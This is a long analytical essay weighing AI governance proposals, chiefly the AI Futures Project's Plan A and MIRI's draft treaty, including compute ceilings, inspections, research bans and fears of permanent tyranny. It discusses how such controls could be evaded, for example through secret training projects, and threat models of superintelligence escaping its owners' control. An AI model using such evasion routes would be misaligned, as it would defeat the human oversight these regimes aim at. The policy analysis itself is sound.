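One of the most common fears about Plan A is that its rules for data centres would eventually extend to the billions of phones and personal computers they leave out. Alexander replies that the rules cover chips like the H100, which he prices at $40,000, so hardly anyone owns one unknowingly. Ordinary devices are very poor substitutes because they have too little memory and communicate too slowly. The largest successful training run spread over many locations was only about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run, and even that run used AI chips.

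The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model this way would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. A government might barely manage that, but not in secret.

The estimate holds only while there are about as many devices as today. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the authors would consider a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total production and manufacturers trade permits, or redesigning consumer chips to make them useless for training AI. The government could also combine the two by requiring permits only for ordinary chips. At present growth rates, output would double by the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven boom could make that happen sooner. Alexander says nobody would need a licence to own a laptop, but laptops might cost more for a while.

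The 5 to 10% figure is the weak point because it depends on how much computation a dangerous model takes. If better algorithms halved that amount every year, then after five years 0.16 to 0.31% of the world's devices would be enough to train a model as capable as today's best. Plan A would slow the search for better algorithms by banning some of the research, but it would also make public whatever the companies found.

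Alexander accepts the general problem. He writes that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, a deal that neither side can cheat on becomes impossible, and that stopping the trend entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". This matches the critics' prediction that enforcement will spread. Plan A is meant to avoid this by finishing before then.

Redesigning chips may also be difficult. Computer graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying grids of numbers, so a designer can make a gaming chip slow at AI training but would struggle to make it incapable of it. Manufacturers would design chips to fall just within any legal limit, as Nvidia did with the H20 under the 2023 export limits, and regulators would have to keep revising the limit.

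### The case that Plan A spreads power

The AI Futures Project compares its plan with the outcome it expects otherwise, in which some company builds superintelligence first and a tiny group of people, or possibly one person, controls the only such systems for some months. The Project thinks this could amount to taking over the world even if the AIs did exactly what they were told.

Under Plan A, the ceiling would stop the leader from pulling away, and the published research would help others catch up. Smaller countries would get data centres and a share of compute in return for joining. AI 2040 predicts that if governments adopt the plan, by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter as much compute as the largest. If the other nine each had exactly a quarter as much as the largest, it would have 31% of the group's total and they would have about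 8% each.

Compulsory publication is a strange limit for a cartel to want. The AI Futures Project expects it to cut AI companies' profits dramatically, and Krier, whose own employer would have to publish, complains that the plan weakens property rights. Stigler's oil refiners, by contrast, welcomed their quotas. On this point the evidence is against the critics, at least for the leading companies.

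Krier's better objection is that the plan would only change who holds the power. He argues that the worst abuses of the past came more often through the state than through commerce. He also says that using a cap to spread technology is like calling rent control a housing-supply policy. The comparison is a bit unfair, because it ignores the published research. But as Krier notes, Epoch AI has found that algorithms have become less important relative to computing power since about 2018. A newcomer with all the leader's methods would still need the chips, and under a cap it would need permission to have them.

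Alexander also doubts that the ten companies, spread across six countries, would give Americans as much choice as the number suggests. American authorities can tell a foreign company to block American users, and in practice foreign companies comply. Americans would then have to get round the block to use those companies.

### Who would receive the scarcity rent

The AI Futures Project's direct reply to the sentence about "scarcity rents" is that the evidence behind every ban would be public. This addresses the part about elites but not the rents, which are enormous in the scenario. In 2032, the United States is capped at 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Buyers are desperate for more, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. At that price, 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion, or about half of US GDP in 2025, although the scenario's economy is growing explosively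 by then.

The public would get much of this money. It would help to pay for a "citizen's dividend", which according to Alexander rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Krier doesn't believe in growth on that scale, and nothing like it has ever happened. But whatever the size of the dividend, a government that sells permits and shares out the proceeds keeps the rent away from insiders, which neither the Diffusion Framework's quotas nor a freeze on data centres would have done.

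It would, however, give the government a financial reason to keep permits scarce. In the worked example, a cap of 50 units brought in 1,500. Cutting the cap to 40 would raise the price to 60, which is 40 above cost, and the revenue to 40 × 40 = 1,600. The value lost to buyers who went without would rise from 450 to 800. A treasury that cared only about revenue would choose 40, as a monopolist would. The scenario partly guards against this by tying the dividend to the amount of compute, so voters gain when there is more of it.

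### Two presidents on the telephone

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses who would decide what to ban, using an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning after its release. This would be very profitable, but it would also undermine the safety checks, which are done before release and rely on the model staying the same. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. The scenario's general rule is that practices are banned when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe.

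The essay's author objects that this is how countries settle disputes when they have no agreement. The World Trade Organization, for instance, was supposed to have a dispute procedure that gave different results from a contest of strength. Plan A has very detailed arrangements for destroying the other side's compute but almost none for settling a dispute before that point. The author asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" He or she doubts that the gap is an oversight, because a tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

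The danger is also harder to detect in this version than in nuclear deterrence. Radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but governments would depend on experts who disagree to judge whether a line of AI research is about to become catastrophic. A country might also use the threat of a mutual shutdown for other purposes. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by starting a shutdown.

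One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well, but would gladly accept a better design. On this view, even improvised bargaining is better than the present situation if both sides can see the research and neither can race ahead. That comparison seems right to me to the extent that one believes in the race, but it is a poor answer to Krier.

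A deal between two leaders would end a valuable line of research worldwide, and nobody could appeal to a court. Other countries would be what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

Publicity would help somewhat. Outsiders learned how BIS had divided its approvals among Chinese buyers only when a House committee released the records. Under Plan A, rival companies and academics could examine the evidence for a ban while the leaders were still arguing about it. They could embarrass the decision-makers but couldn't overrule them.

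The off switch is probably the least worrying of the new powers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, notes that a switch that causes a worldwide shutdown is much less useful to a tyrant than one that cuts off chosen enemies and spares its owner. Licences, resale permits and research bans, by contrast, let officials choose whom to restrict.

### What governments could read

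Inspectors would attach optical taps to a data centre's network cables to check that it is keeping to the deal. The LessWrong essay points out that the taps would give governments physical access, in readable form, to almost everything people do with AI. By the 2030s that could include business plans, engineering designs and an opposition candidate's strategy.

Plan A does provide for zero data retention, but it caps how much computing power may run under that rule:

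| Privacy rule | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the three caps combined |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

A single 150-megawatt data centre could hold the first 100,000. The shares would be higher until the largest cap was reached, but even in 2032 of the scenario, the two private categories together equal only about 2% of the American allowance of 5 billion. The fully private category is also open only to relatively weak models.

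The AI Futures Project answers that the government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and can seize control of a company under the Defense Production Act or block its products with export controls. The June order against Fable supports the claim about export controls. The project argues that the taps would let the public and foreign governments learn what only Washington can find out today, such as the code that trains the most powerful models.

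But the government could reach the conversations as well as the training code, which is all the public would see. A commenter on the essay noted that officials who want chat records today must go to a company and give a reason, which means lying to a third party if the reason is false. With a tap, they would not have to go through the company. Companies can be a real obstacle, as Anthropic showed when it refused to allow domestic surveillance.

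The plan's author who joined the discussion conceded that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of AI use under zero data retention. If so, it is hard to see why the published version has such small private categories.

The ban on open weights matters because open-weight models are the main way to use AI outside a monitored data centre. A medium-sized company can run one on servers it controls, and small firms can sell private access to everyone else. The essay compares this to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it, because they could switch to it and because its users don't stand out as suspicious. Other commenters replied that few people run their own models, and that companies under Plan A, unable to compete on capability, might compete on privacy. European governments using AI for state secrets would also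 have reason to check that nobody was listening.

Alexander calls the ban a drawback, but thinks companies might have stopped releasing leading open-weight models anyway. The newest open-weight models cost over $100 million to train. If a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, few companies will want to give one away. When a commenter warned that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics, the plan's author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst. A government responsible for public safety is unlikely to accept that risk, so the ban would probably survive any negotiation.

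### Keeping the power and dropping the safeguards

Another commenter on the essay generalized this argument. For any plan that deals with the dangers of AI without concentrating power, the commenter argued, there is an otherwise identical plan in which the governments and companies carrying it out keep the power for themselves. They would rationally choose the second plan, so the commenter asked why China would sign Plan A when it could propose Plan A without the privacy rules.

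The plan's author replied that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be far better than one dictator. That is true, but it is a much weaker claim than the original.

As a general law the argument proves too much, because it would rule out constitutions, and some constitutions do restrain the people in charge. They usually work when a breach hurts somebody strong enough to resist it. Applied to Plan A, that test gives mixed results:

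| Part of Plan A | Who would have reason to object if a government dropped it |
|---|---|
| Chip registration and inspection | The other superpower |
| Ceiling on capability | The other superpower |
| Published research | The other superpower, and companies trying to catch up |
| Chips for smaller countries | Those countries, which have little leverage |
| Zero data retention | Users, if they found out |

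Krier similarly says that the verification system can detect a government leaving the plan but would not stop one from abusing it.

Alexander worries that "a less-idealistic government" could ban open weights and never require companies to publish their algorithms. A treaty offers some protection against that, since access to American research is one of China's main reasons to sign. If politicians instead adopted parts of Plan A as national law, no foreign government could insist on publication, and the outcome Alexander fears would be more likely.

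### Is this ordinary regulation?

Alexander thinks it is absurd to use words like "dystopia" for rules that resemble those for many other products, including controlled medicines such as Xanax. He expects chipmaking to go from being regulated about as strictly as the average American industry to being regulated more strictly than 95% of them. He based that figure on three guesses (his own, a chip expert's and Claude's), which ranged from the 75th to the 97th percentile.

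He guesses that chip prices would rise by "a few percent", while the price of a given amount of computing power falls 30% a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 3% increase in about a month, though the trend has been unreliable during the 2026 chip shortage. His guess is plausible for registration and inspections, because only a few very large companies would have to do most of the paperwork.

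Alexander's comparison with ordinary industries works for the inspections but not for the caps, because a limit on quantity can raise prices much more than paperwork does. In the worked example, new paperwork might raise the cost of a unit from 20 to 21, while the cap raised its price from 20 to 50. Permits in the scenario are expensive because demand far exceeds the cap, so the full plan would raise the price of compute by more than "a few percent".

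Alexander also argues that Americans already accept far more surveillance than they notice. Banks check whom their customers pay. The January 2026 export rule already requires chip sellers to screen their buyers. After a shooting in Canada in February 2026 killed eight people, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police before the company decided not to. Alexander says only something like Plan A, with its zero data retention, would end this kind of monitoring.

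The examples show that rejecting Plan A would not guarantee privacy, but they don't show that the plan would improve matters, because its fully private category would be so small. OpenAI's employees also had to decide whether to involve the state, whereas the taps would connect the state directly. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He grants that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism.

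Mowshowitz thinks most of this dispute is about whether superintelligence is coming. He writes that someone who doubts it should oppose Plan A because it has real downsides. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a rapid takeoff and a risk of losing control. Alexander doesn't expect governments to impose such restrictions until the danger is clearer, and in the scenario, the plan stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029.

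Buterin, who is unsure which side is right, suggests that both camps agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an extraordinary pandemic. If enough of them occurred, both camps would become much more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anybody would honour the agreement, since people have crossed earlier red lines with little thought. A statute could help by making the controls lapse unless the triggers had occurred.

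### Would the countries sign, and would the deal last?

Friedman's main objection is that a shared danger doesn't produce a bargain. Plan A offers China American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The AI Futures Project replies that China is losing the race and will realize that a tie is better. The LessWrong essay expresses less confidence that China is losing. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots and electricity.

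Friedman also argues that the scenario gives each government the other's strengths, with the United States suddenly directing private industry as China does and China accepting outside auditors as an American company might. But Congress controls federal spending, courts protect property, and the Chinese Communist Party has little desire to let foreigners inspect its military computing. He would start with hotlines, limited inspections, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and concessions that either side could reverse.

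Plan A expresses more concern that its compute limits will end too soon than that they will last forever, which is what critics of such limits usually fear. As precedents, Alexander cites the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which lapsed in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its part, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss could also support a secret project that became dangerous after a decade or so. Plan A therefore proposes to use the time quickly.

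If the deal collapsed, the world could end up worse off than if nobody had signed it. Forethought objects that the deal holds back software while chips accumulate. If it broke down in 2033, companies would restart the race with about 100 times as much compute, and the intelligence explosion that the deal was supposed to prevent would go much faster.

The deal would have no fixed expiry date. If it held until around 2040 and people were confident by then that their AIs were safe, they would give those AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and the AIs would advise on when to build superintelligence. Alexander writes that if the AIs recommended waiting until 2100, people should wait. Those who collected permit revenue would then receive it for another sixty years.

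Plan A is not close to happening. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw room for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee eight days later. According to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because there are no usable tools yet for supervising them while they run. Governments that agreed to a pause in alarm, before those tools were ready, would get something much closer to the stricter worldwide ceiling that MIRI proposes.

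## MIRI's draft treaty: a worldwide ceiling on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop AI well short of the level Plan A would allow, which is that of the best human experts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty that would bar everyone in the world from training a model as large as several that people could already download for free.

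MIRI's leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The treaty's drafters make a weaker claim, that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They admit that no government is ready to sign, and they outline milder steps that could lead up to the treaty, starting with joint declarations and limited disclosures.

### What the treaty would forbid

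Member countries would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

To get permission for a mid-sized run, a developer would have to submit its code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an official whitelist. The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the ceiling.

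The draft treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters above this threshold might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because so few can't train a large model in a reasonable time. They assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers and reach half their top speed. The same assumptions give these times for other runs and for a very large data centre:

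| Size of run, in FLOP | What it corresponds to | On 16 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Permission needed above this | 7.3 days | 1.7 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Banned above this | 2 years | 2.8 hours |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 6 years | 8.4 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 10 years | 14 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 40 years | 2.3 days |

Under the slower assumptions Sastry and colleagues used for GPT-4, 16 H100s would take 24 days to reach the lower threshold and almost seven years to reach the ceiling.

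A large data centre could exceed the ceiling in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to constantly monitor what the chips were doing, as well as know where they were. They would use cameras, power meters and their own staff on site. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the ceiling, and there must be many more now. The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 27 and a hundredth of the one in SB 53. At the H100 rental price of March 2026, a run at the ceiling would cost between about $0.7 million and $2.2 million, depending on how efficiently the chips ran. Universities and small start-ups can afford that, so the limit would affect far more organizations than the handful of companies that the American bills cover.

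### Two governments with a veto

A council would run the treaty, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. It could act only if all its members agreed. It would appoint the head of the technical body, and each member could veto that body's decisions. The head could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments and join debates by invitation, but only the council could amend the treaty.

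*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was more democratic. It had a council of fifteen, ten of them elected, that decided most questions by majority. A developer could go ahead with a mid-sized training run if officials did not respond to its request or ask for more time within 30 days. The November text has neither provision. It more realistically reflects who has power over AI, and it gives everyone else less protection.

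Countries that refused to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions and diplomacy. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether or not it had signed. A member that attacked would need "credible evidence" but not the council's approval. It would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat was over, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

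The council would review each attack afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Either could also veto a surprise inspection on its own territory, which no other country could do. The two would therefore rely heavily on their own intelligence services to catch each other cheating, as the draft anticipates.

A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster above the 16-chip limit. It could still face attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

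### How the ceiling would end, and why it might have to fall first

The treaty would have no expiry date, and none of its fifteen articles lists conditions for lifting the ceiling. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have had years of success in solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They would also want expert agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power, and meeting all of these conditions could take decades.

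Even if most of the world thought the conditions had been met, the United States or China could keep the ceiling in place by withholding its consent. Critics who predict that limits will outlast the reasons for them could cite this veto as a clear example.

But the more immediate pressure would be to tighten the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh as much after three years. To keep unmonitored developers from reaching the same abilities, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 H100 chips to about 0.6 of one. The limit would next have to cover ordinary consumer computers, but MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those and thinks it would be wrong to try. This is its main reason for also proposing to ban research into more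 efficient AI.

### Aguirre's higher ceilings

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to stop superintelligence while leaving much more room for other AI than MIRI's draft treaty would. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any AI output, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. It would also limit the speed at which an AI system may run to 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 100,000 H100 chips can do at full speed.

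When Aguirre wrote, no developer had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model. If the computation used in the largest training runs has kept doubling every six months, some developer has probably reached that level since. Below the ceiling, Aguirre would rely on lawsuits and licences. A company that built a system combining great ability, generality and autonomy would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if the company was not at fault, and its executives might be personally liable.

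Aguirre expects this to need little surveillance, because officials could check how much computing took place without seeing anyone's data. Still, he suggests that chips could carry a meter and stop working unless the authority renewed their permission. He concedes in a footnote that at the national level this looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation". He prefers it to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

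The gap between the two ceilings may be smaller than it looks. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the best general models, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in seven and a half years what takes 10²⁷ today. A government that started with his ceiling would have to lower it to MIRI's by then to keep the same abilities out of reach. He admits that the limit would not be useful for very long on such a trend.

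### Who would own the last good models

The treaty's rules seem to favor companies that already have large models, though MIRI makes no prediction about who would profit. These companies could keep selling models they had trained before the ban, and nobody could lawfully build a rival. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have used a hundred times as much computation as any newcomer was allowed, and the research ban would prevent newcomers from making up the difference with better methods.

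This is an unusually strong form of grandfathering. In a trade with a fixed number of permits, a newcomer can buy one from a holder, but the treaty would offer no permits to buy, only exemptions for specific uses. It also would not tax the old models or require their owners to share them, so the owners would keep the scarcity rent.

Open-weight models would greatly reduce that rent. Suppose the best closed model is worth $130 a month to a customer, the best open one is worth $100, and each costs $20 a month to run. Anyone can offer the open model, so competition pushes its price down to about $20, which leaves the customer $80 better off. The closed model's owner can charge at most $50 before the customer switches, so its rent is $30. Without the open model or any other competitor, it could charge up to $130 and earn $110 in rent.

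But the $30 would last much longer than it does today. Open models are now likely to catch up within about a year, so a company has to keep spending enormous sums on new models to stay ahead. Under the treaty, it could stay ahead without that spending. The few companies with similar closed models might still compete on price, but they would all know that no new competitor could arrive.

Open models would also give people some privacy that Plan A would deny them. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and a group of 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A medium-sized company could therefore run the model on its own machines, below the limit for monitoring. MIRI accepts that it is too late to prevent this.

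If companies expected the treaty, each would have a strong reason to finish the largest model it could before the deadline. The gradual version would give them plenty of time, because it begins with years of talks and voluntary disclosures. Negotiations could therefore speed up the race that MIRI wants to end.

As under Dean and Larsen's research cap, computing power would probably get cheaper at first. On the same demand curve, moving all the computing power used for capability research to other work would lower the price to about 35, compared with 46 under their 15% cap. But the treaty would also let the council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to enough to replace old ones and allow "modest expansion". AI chips last only a few years, so a strict production limit would soon make them scarce again.

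### Could enforcement lead to permanent tyranny?

Some critics think a worldwide limit could itself be a catastrophe, because whoever enforced it might use the powers of enforcement to rule permanently. With good enough surveillance, they argue, nobody could ever remove such a ruler.

The most direct version is in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by thedavidsj, a blogger who says he helped lead work advising the American government on chip export controls. He argues that whoever controls the world's computing power must have great power, because computing power is so important and the controls would have to be so severe. He adds that introducing the controls while democracies are weakening makes abuse more likely. He thinks the result could be worse than extinction, because it could combine lasting oppression with vast suffering.

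Supporters of controls often compare AI chips to uranium, and he has a good reply. A government can make sure that uranium goes only to power stations without knowing how anyone uses the electricity. But AI applications run on the chips themselves, so a government that wants to stop dangerous uses has to look at what people do with the chips. He spent months searching for a technical method that would identify dangerous uses without intruding on other users, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

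MIRI's partial answer is to have inspectors fit slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent large training runs without anyone reading conversations. This works if the danger comes only from training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, and warned that controls would have to become more invasive once it did. SB 27's waiting period reflects how much AI research today's models can do. A treaty signed today would probably have to cover what people do with their models, and the blogger's objection is strongest against that kind of control.

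His argument also depends on the controls being severe. He accepts some export controls and identity checks on buyers, so the argument does not apply equally to every limit on chips.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions that have no fixed end and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Such restrictions might begin as temporary measures. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. An AI pause that ended only when companies could prove their systems safe might last for decades, because nobody knows how to prove that.

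Barnett argues that a long pause would get harder to enforce every year. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years, so it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about that much computation. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, prices that halve every two or three years would cancel the increase in about a decade. Any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a world police state, though he calls this uncertain.

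His figure is exactly MIRI's ceiling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* also uses 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning. If this estimate is right, the ceiling alone would prevent human-level AI only until somebody found a way of learning as efficient as the brain's, so the treaty again depends on its research ban.

Barnett's examples support only part of his case. Countries have restricted atmospheric nuclear tests, human cloning and the editing of human embryos for decades without building a police state. A Chinese scientist broke the norm against gene-edited babies in 2018, and the damage was limited. MIRI cannot accept even one such failure, because it thinks the first superintelligence could kill everyone. The treaty is pushed towards total surveillance much more by this belief than by the length of the pause. Barnett would accept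 a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence came close to showing that.

Also in 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. She thought governments were unlikely ever to agree to such a pause, but she also objected to a pause by only some countries. She expected the least cautious researchers to move elsewhere and cheaper hardware to pile up, leading to a sudden jump when the pause ended. After ten years, she expected chips to offer 16 times as much performance for the money.

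The dilemma holds only if no useful option exists between a pause that people evade and a world government. A treaty with inspectors might last five years, despite some cheating, and then end. That could allow time for valuable safety research but not for anybody to build a lasting tyranny. MIRI can't easily use this reply, because it wants a halt that could last for decades.

### MIRI's reply about concentrated power

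Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They answer, as the AI Futures Project does for Plan A, that the alternative is far worse, because a company's superintelligence might leave "perhaps 1-10 individuals" in control. They argue that a halt would give people time to design institutions that could prevent this.

The reply is persuasive because critics of state power often write as if the alternative were a healthy market. But it applies only if the superintelligence obeys its owners, and MIRI thinks nobody knows how to achieve that. In MIRI's view, the race would much more likely kill those one to ten people along with everybody else. Its main argument for the treaty is therefore the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely has more reason to take seriously the warning about a few all-powerful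 owners.

The warning also assumes that one group gets far ahead. If several companies stay close together and open-weight models follow within months, power would be spread more widely. But an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one. Whether this would happen is one of the main disagreements about AI.

As with Plan A, having two rivals in charge would protect each government from the other but do much less for their citizens. Each government would create an agency to watch and punish its own researchers, and the other government would have little reason to object if that agency went too far.

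### Carlsmith's weighing of restraint

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, tries harder than most supporters of a slowdown to account for its downsides. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He favours preparing to restrain AI development, but says he worries most that restraint could concentrate power.

A national regulator can approve or stop a company's AI project without owning any AI, as the American aviation regulator certifies planes without building them. Separating the regulator from the developer is harder between rival countries, because the US government would not trust an inspector who might pass its secrets to China. The obvious solutions are to pool the research or let one dominant power enforce the rules, but both give the same party the strongest AI and the authority over it. MIRI's draft treaty avoids part of this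 problem by allowing nobody to train beyond its ceiling, but the problem would return as soon as governments wanted to lift the ceiling.

Carlsmith also estimates how long a pause would be worthwhile. Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other disasters, so delaying it also carries risks. He puts the average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a pause could easily do that for a few years, but is less sure about decades. For the same reason, he criticises advocates who would keep restrictions until there is something like proof of safety.

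He doubts that governments could sustain a very long pause anyway. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months and the leading project stops, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years. One with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. A real pause would slow these efficiency gains, but by an uncertain amount, because research is hard to police.

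How much force a treaty needs depends partly on how much its members want to cheat, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about this than Barnett. Suppose a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it rushes to build superintelligence, a 60% risk if its rival builds it first, and a 10% risk if both go slowly. It makes sense to race if the rival is racing, but once the rival has stopped, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so a sensible government would stop too. Such a treaty would mostly need to reassure members that the others have stopped. However, the others would have to force a government to comply if it thought the danger was imaginary.

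### What a comparison would need

A treaty is worth its risks if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than it increases the chance of permanent tyranny, after weighting each by how bad it would be. Suppose, for illustration, that an unrestrained race carries a 10% risk of extinction and a 5% risk of permanent tyranny, and that the treaty would cut the extinction risk to 4%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the treaty is better as long as its own risk of tyranny is below 11%. If tyranny is twice as bad as extinction, as the blogger's argument allows, the limit drops to 8%. If the outcomes are equally bad but the race carries only a 1% risk of extinction, which the treaty cuts to 0.4%, the limit is 5.6%, so the treaty could add less than 0.6 percentage points to the risk of tyranny.

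How long enforcement lasts matters as much as any of these figures. If it carried a 0.5% risk of permanent tyranny each year, the cumulative risk would be about 2.5% after five years and 14% after thirty. Carlsmith's simple calculation leaves this risk out. With it added to his 0.1% for other catastrophes, each further year of delay would have to cut the danger from AI by at least 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. That seems plausible early in a pause, when researchers can solve the easier problems, but much less so in its twentieth year.

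Nobody has produced convincing numbers for this comparison. Scher and colleagues cite surveys as evidence of the danger from AI, but do not estimate how much their treaty would reduce that danger or how likely governments would be to abuse the treaty. thedavidsj says the risk from draconian controls is probably much greater than the risk they prevent, but gives no figures for either. Barnett estimates the chance of a long pause but not the chance that one ends in tyranny. Carlsmith says that working out the net effect on concentrated power is beyond his scope.

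There is little useful precedent, so each side can choose the comparison that suits it. Inspectors have checked nuclear and chemical sites under treaties for decades without creating a tyranny, but none of those treaties covered a technology that ordinary businesses use for almost everything. There is also no record of what a company does once it has a superintelligence.

The treaty's drafters could lower the risk of tyranny without knowing how large it is, for example by adding an expiry clause, a safeguard Carlsmith mentions. If the ceiling lapsed every five years unless both governments renewed it, either could end it by not renewing. Under the November draft, the ceiling stays in place unless both act to end it. MIRI would object that the limit might then lapse while the danger was still growing, and that a single lapse could be fatal.

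## Bans on lines of research, from nuclear secrecy to AI algorithms

A limit on training computation becomes less effective each time somebody finds a way to train an equally good model with less of it. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the limit effective for long.

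### Why the ceiling needs a research ban

The draft assumes that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold, the ratio between the draft's two thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, in ln 100 ÷ ln 3 = 4.2 years. A run that needs no permission (about thirteen months' work for a single H100 at 30% efficiency) could then produce a model as good as today's largest legal run would. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would by then take 10²⁴, which is within the ceiling.

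Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues worry that another such jump would give inspectors little warning, and that an entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

Better hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that would cut the cost of a given ability almost fourfold each year, which is one reason the draft also restricts chip research.

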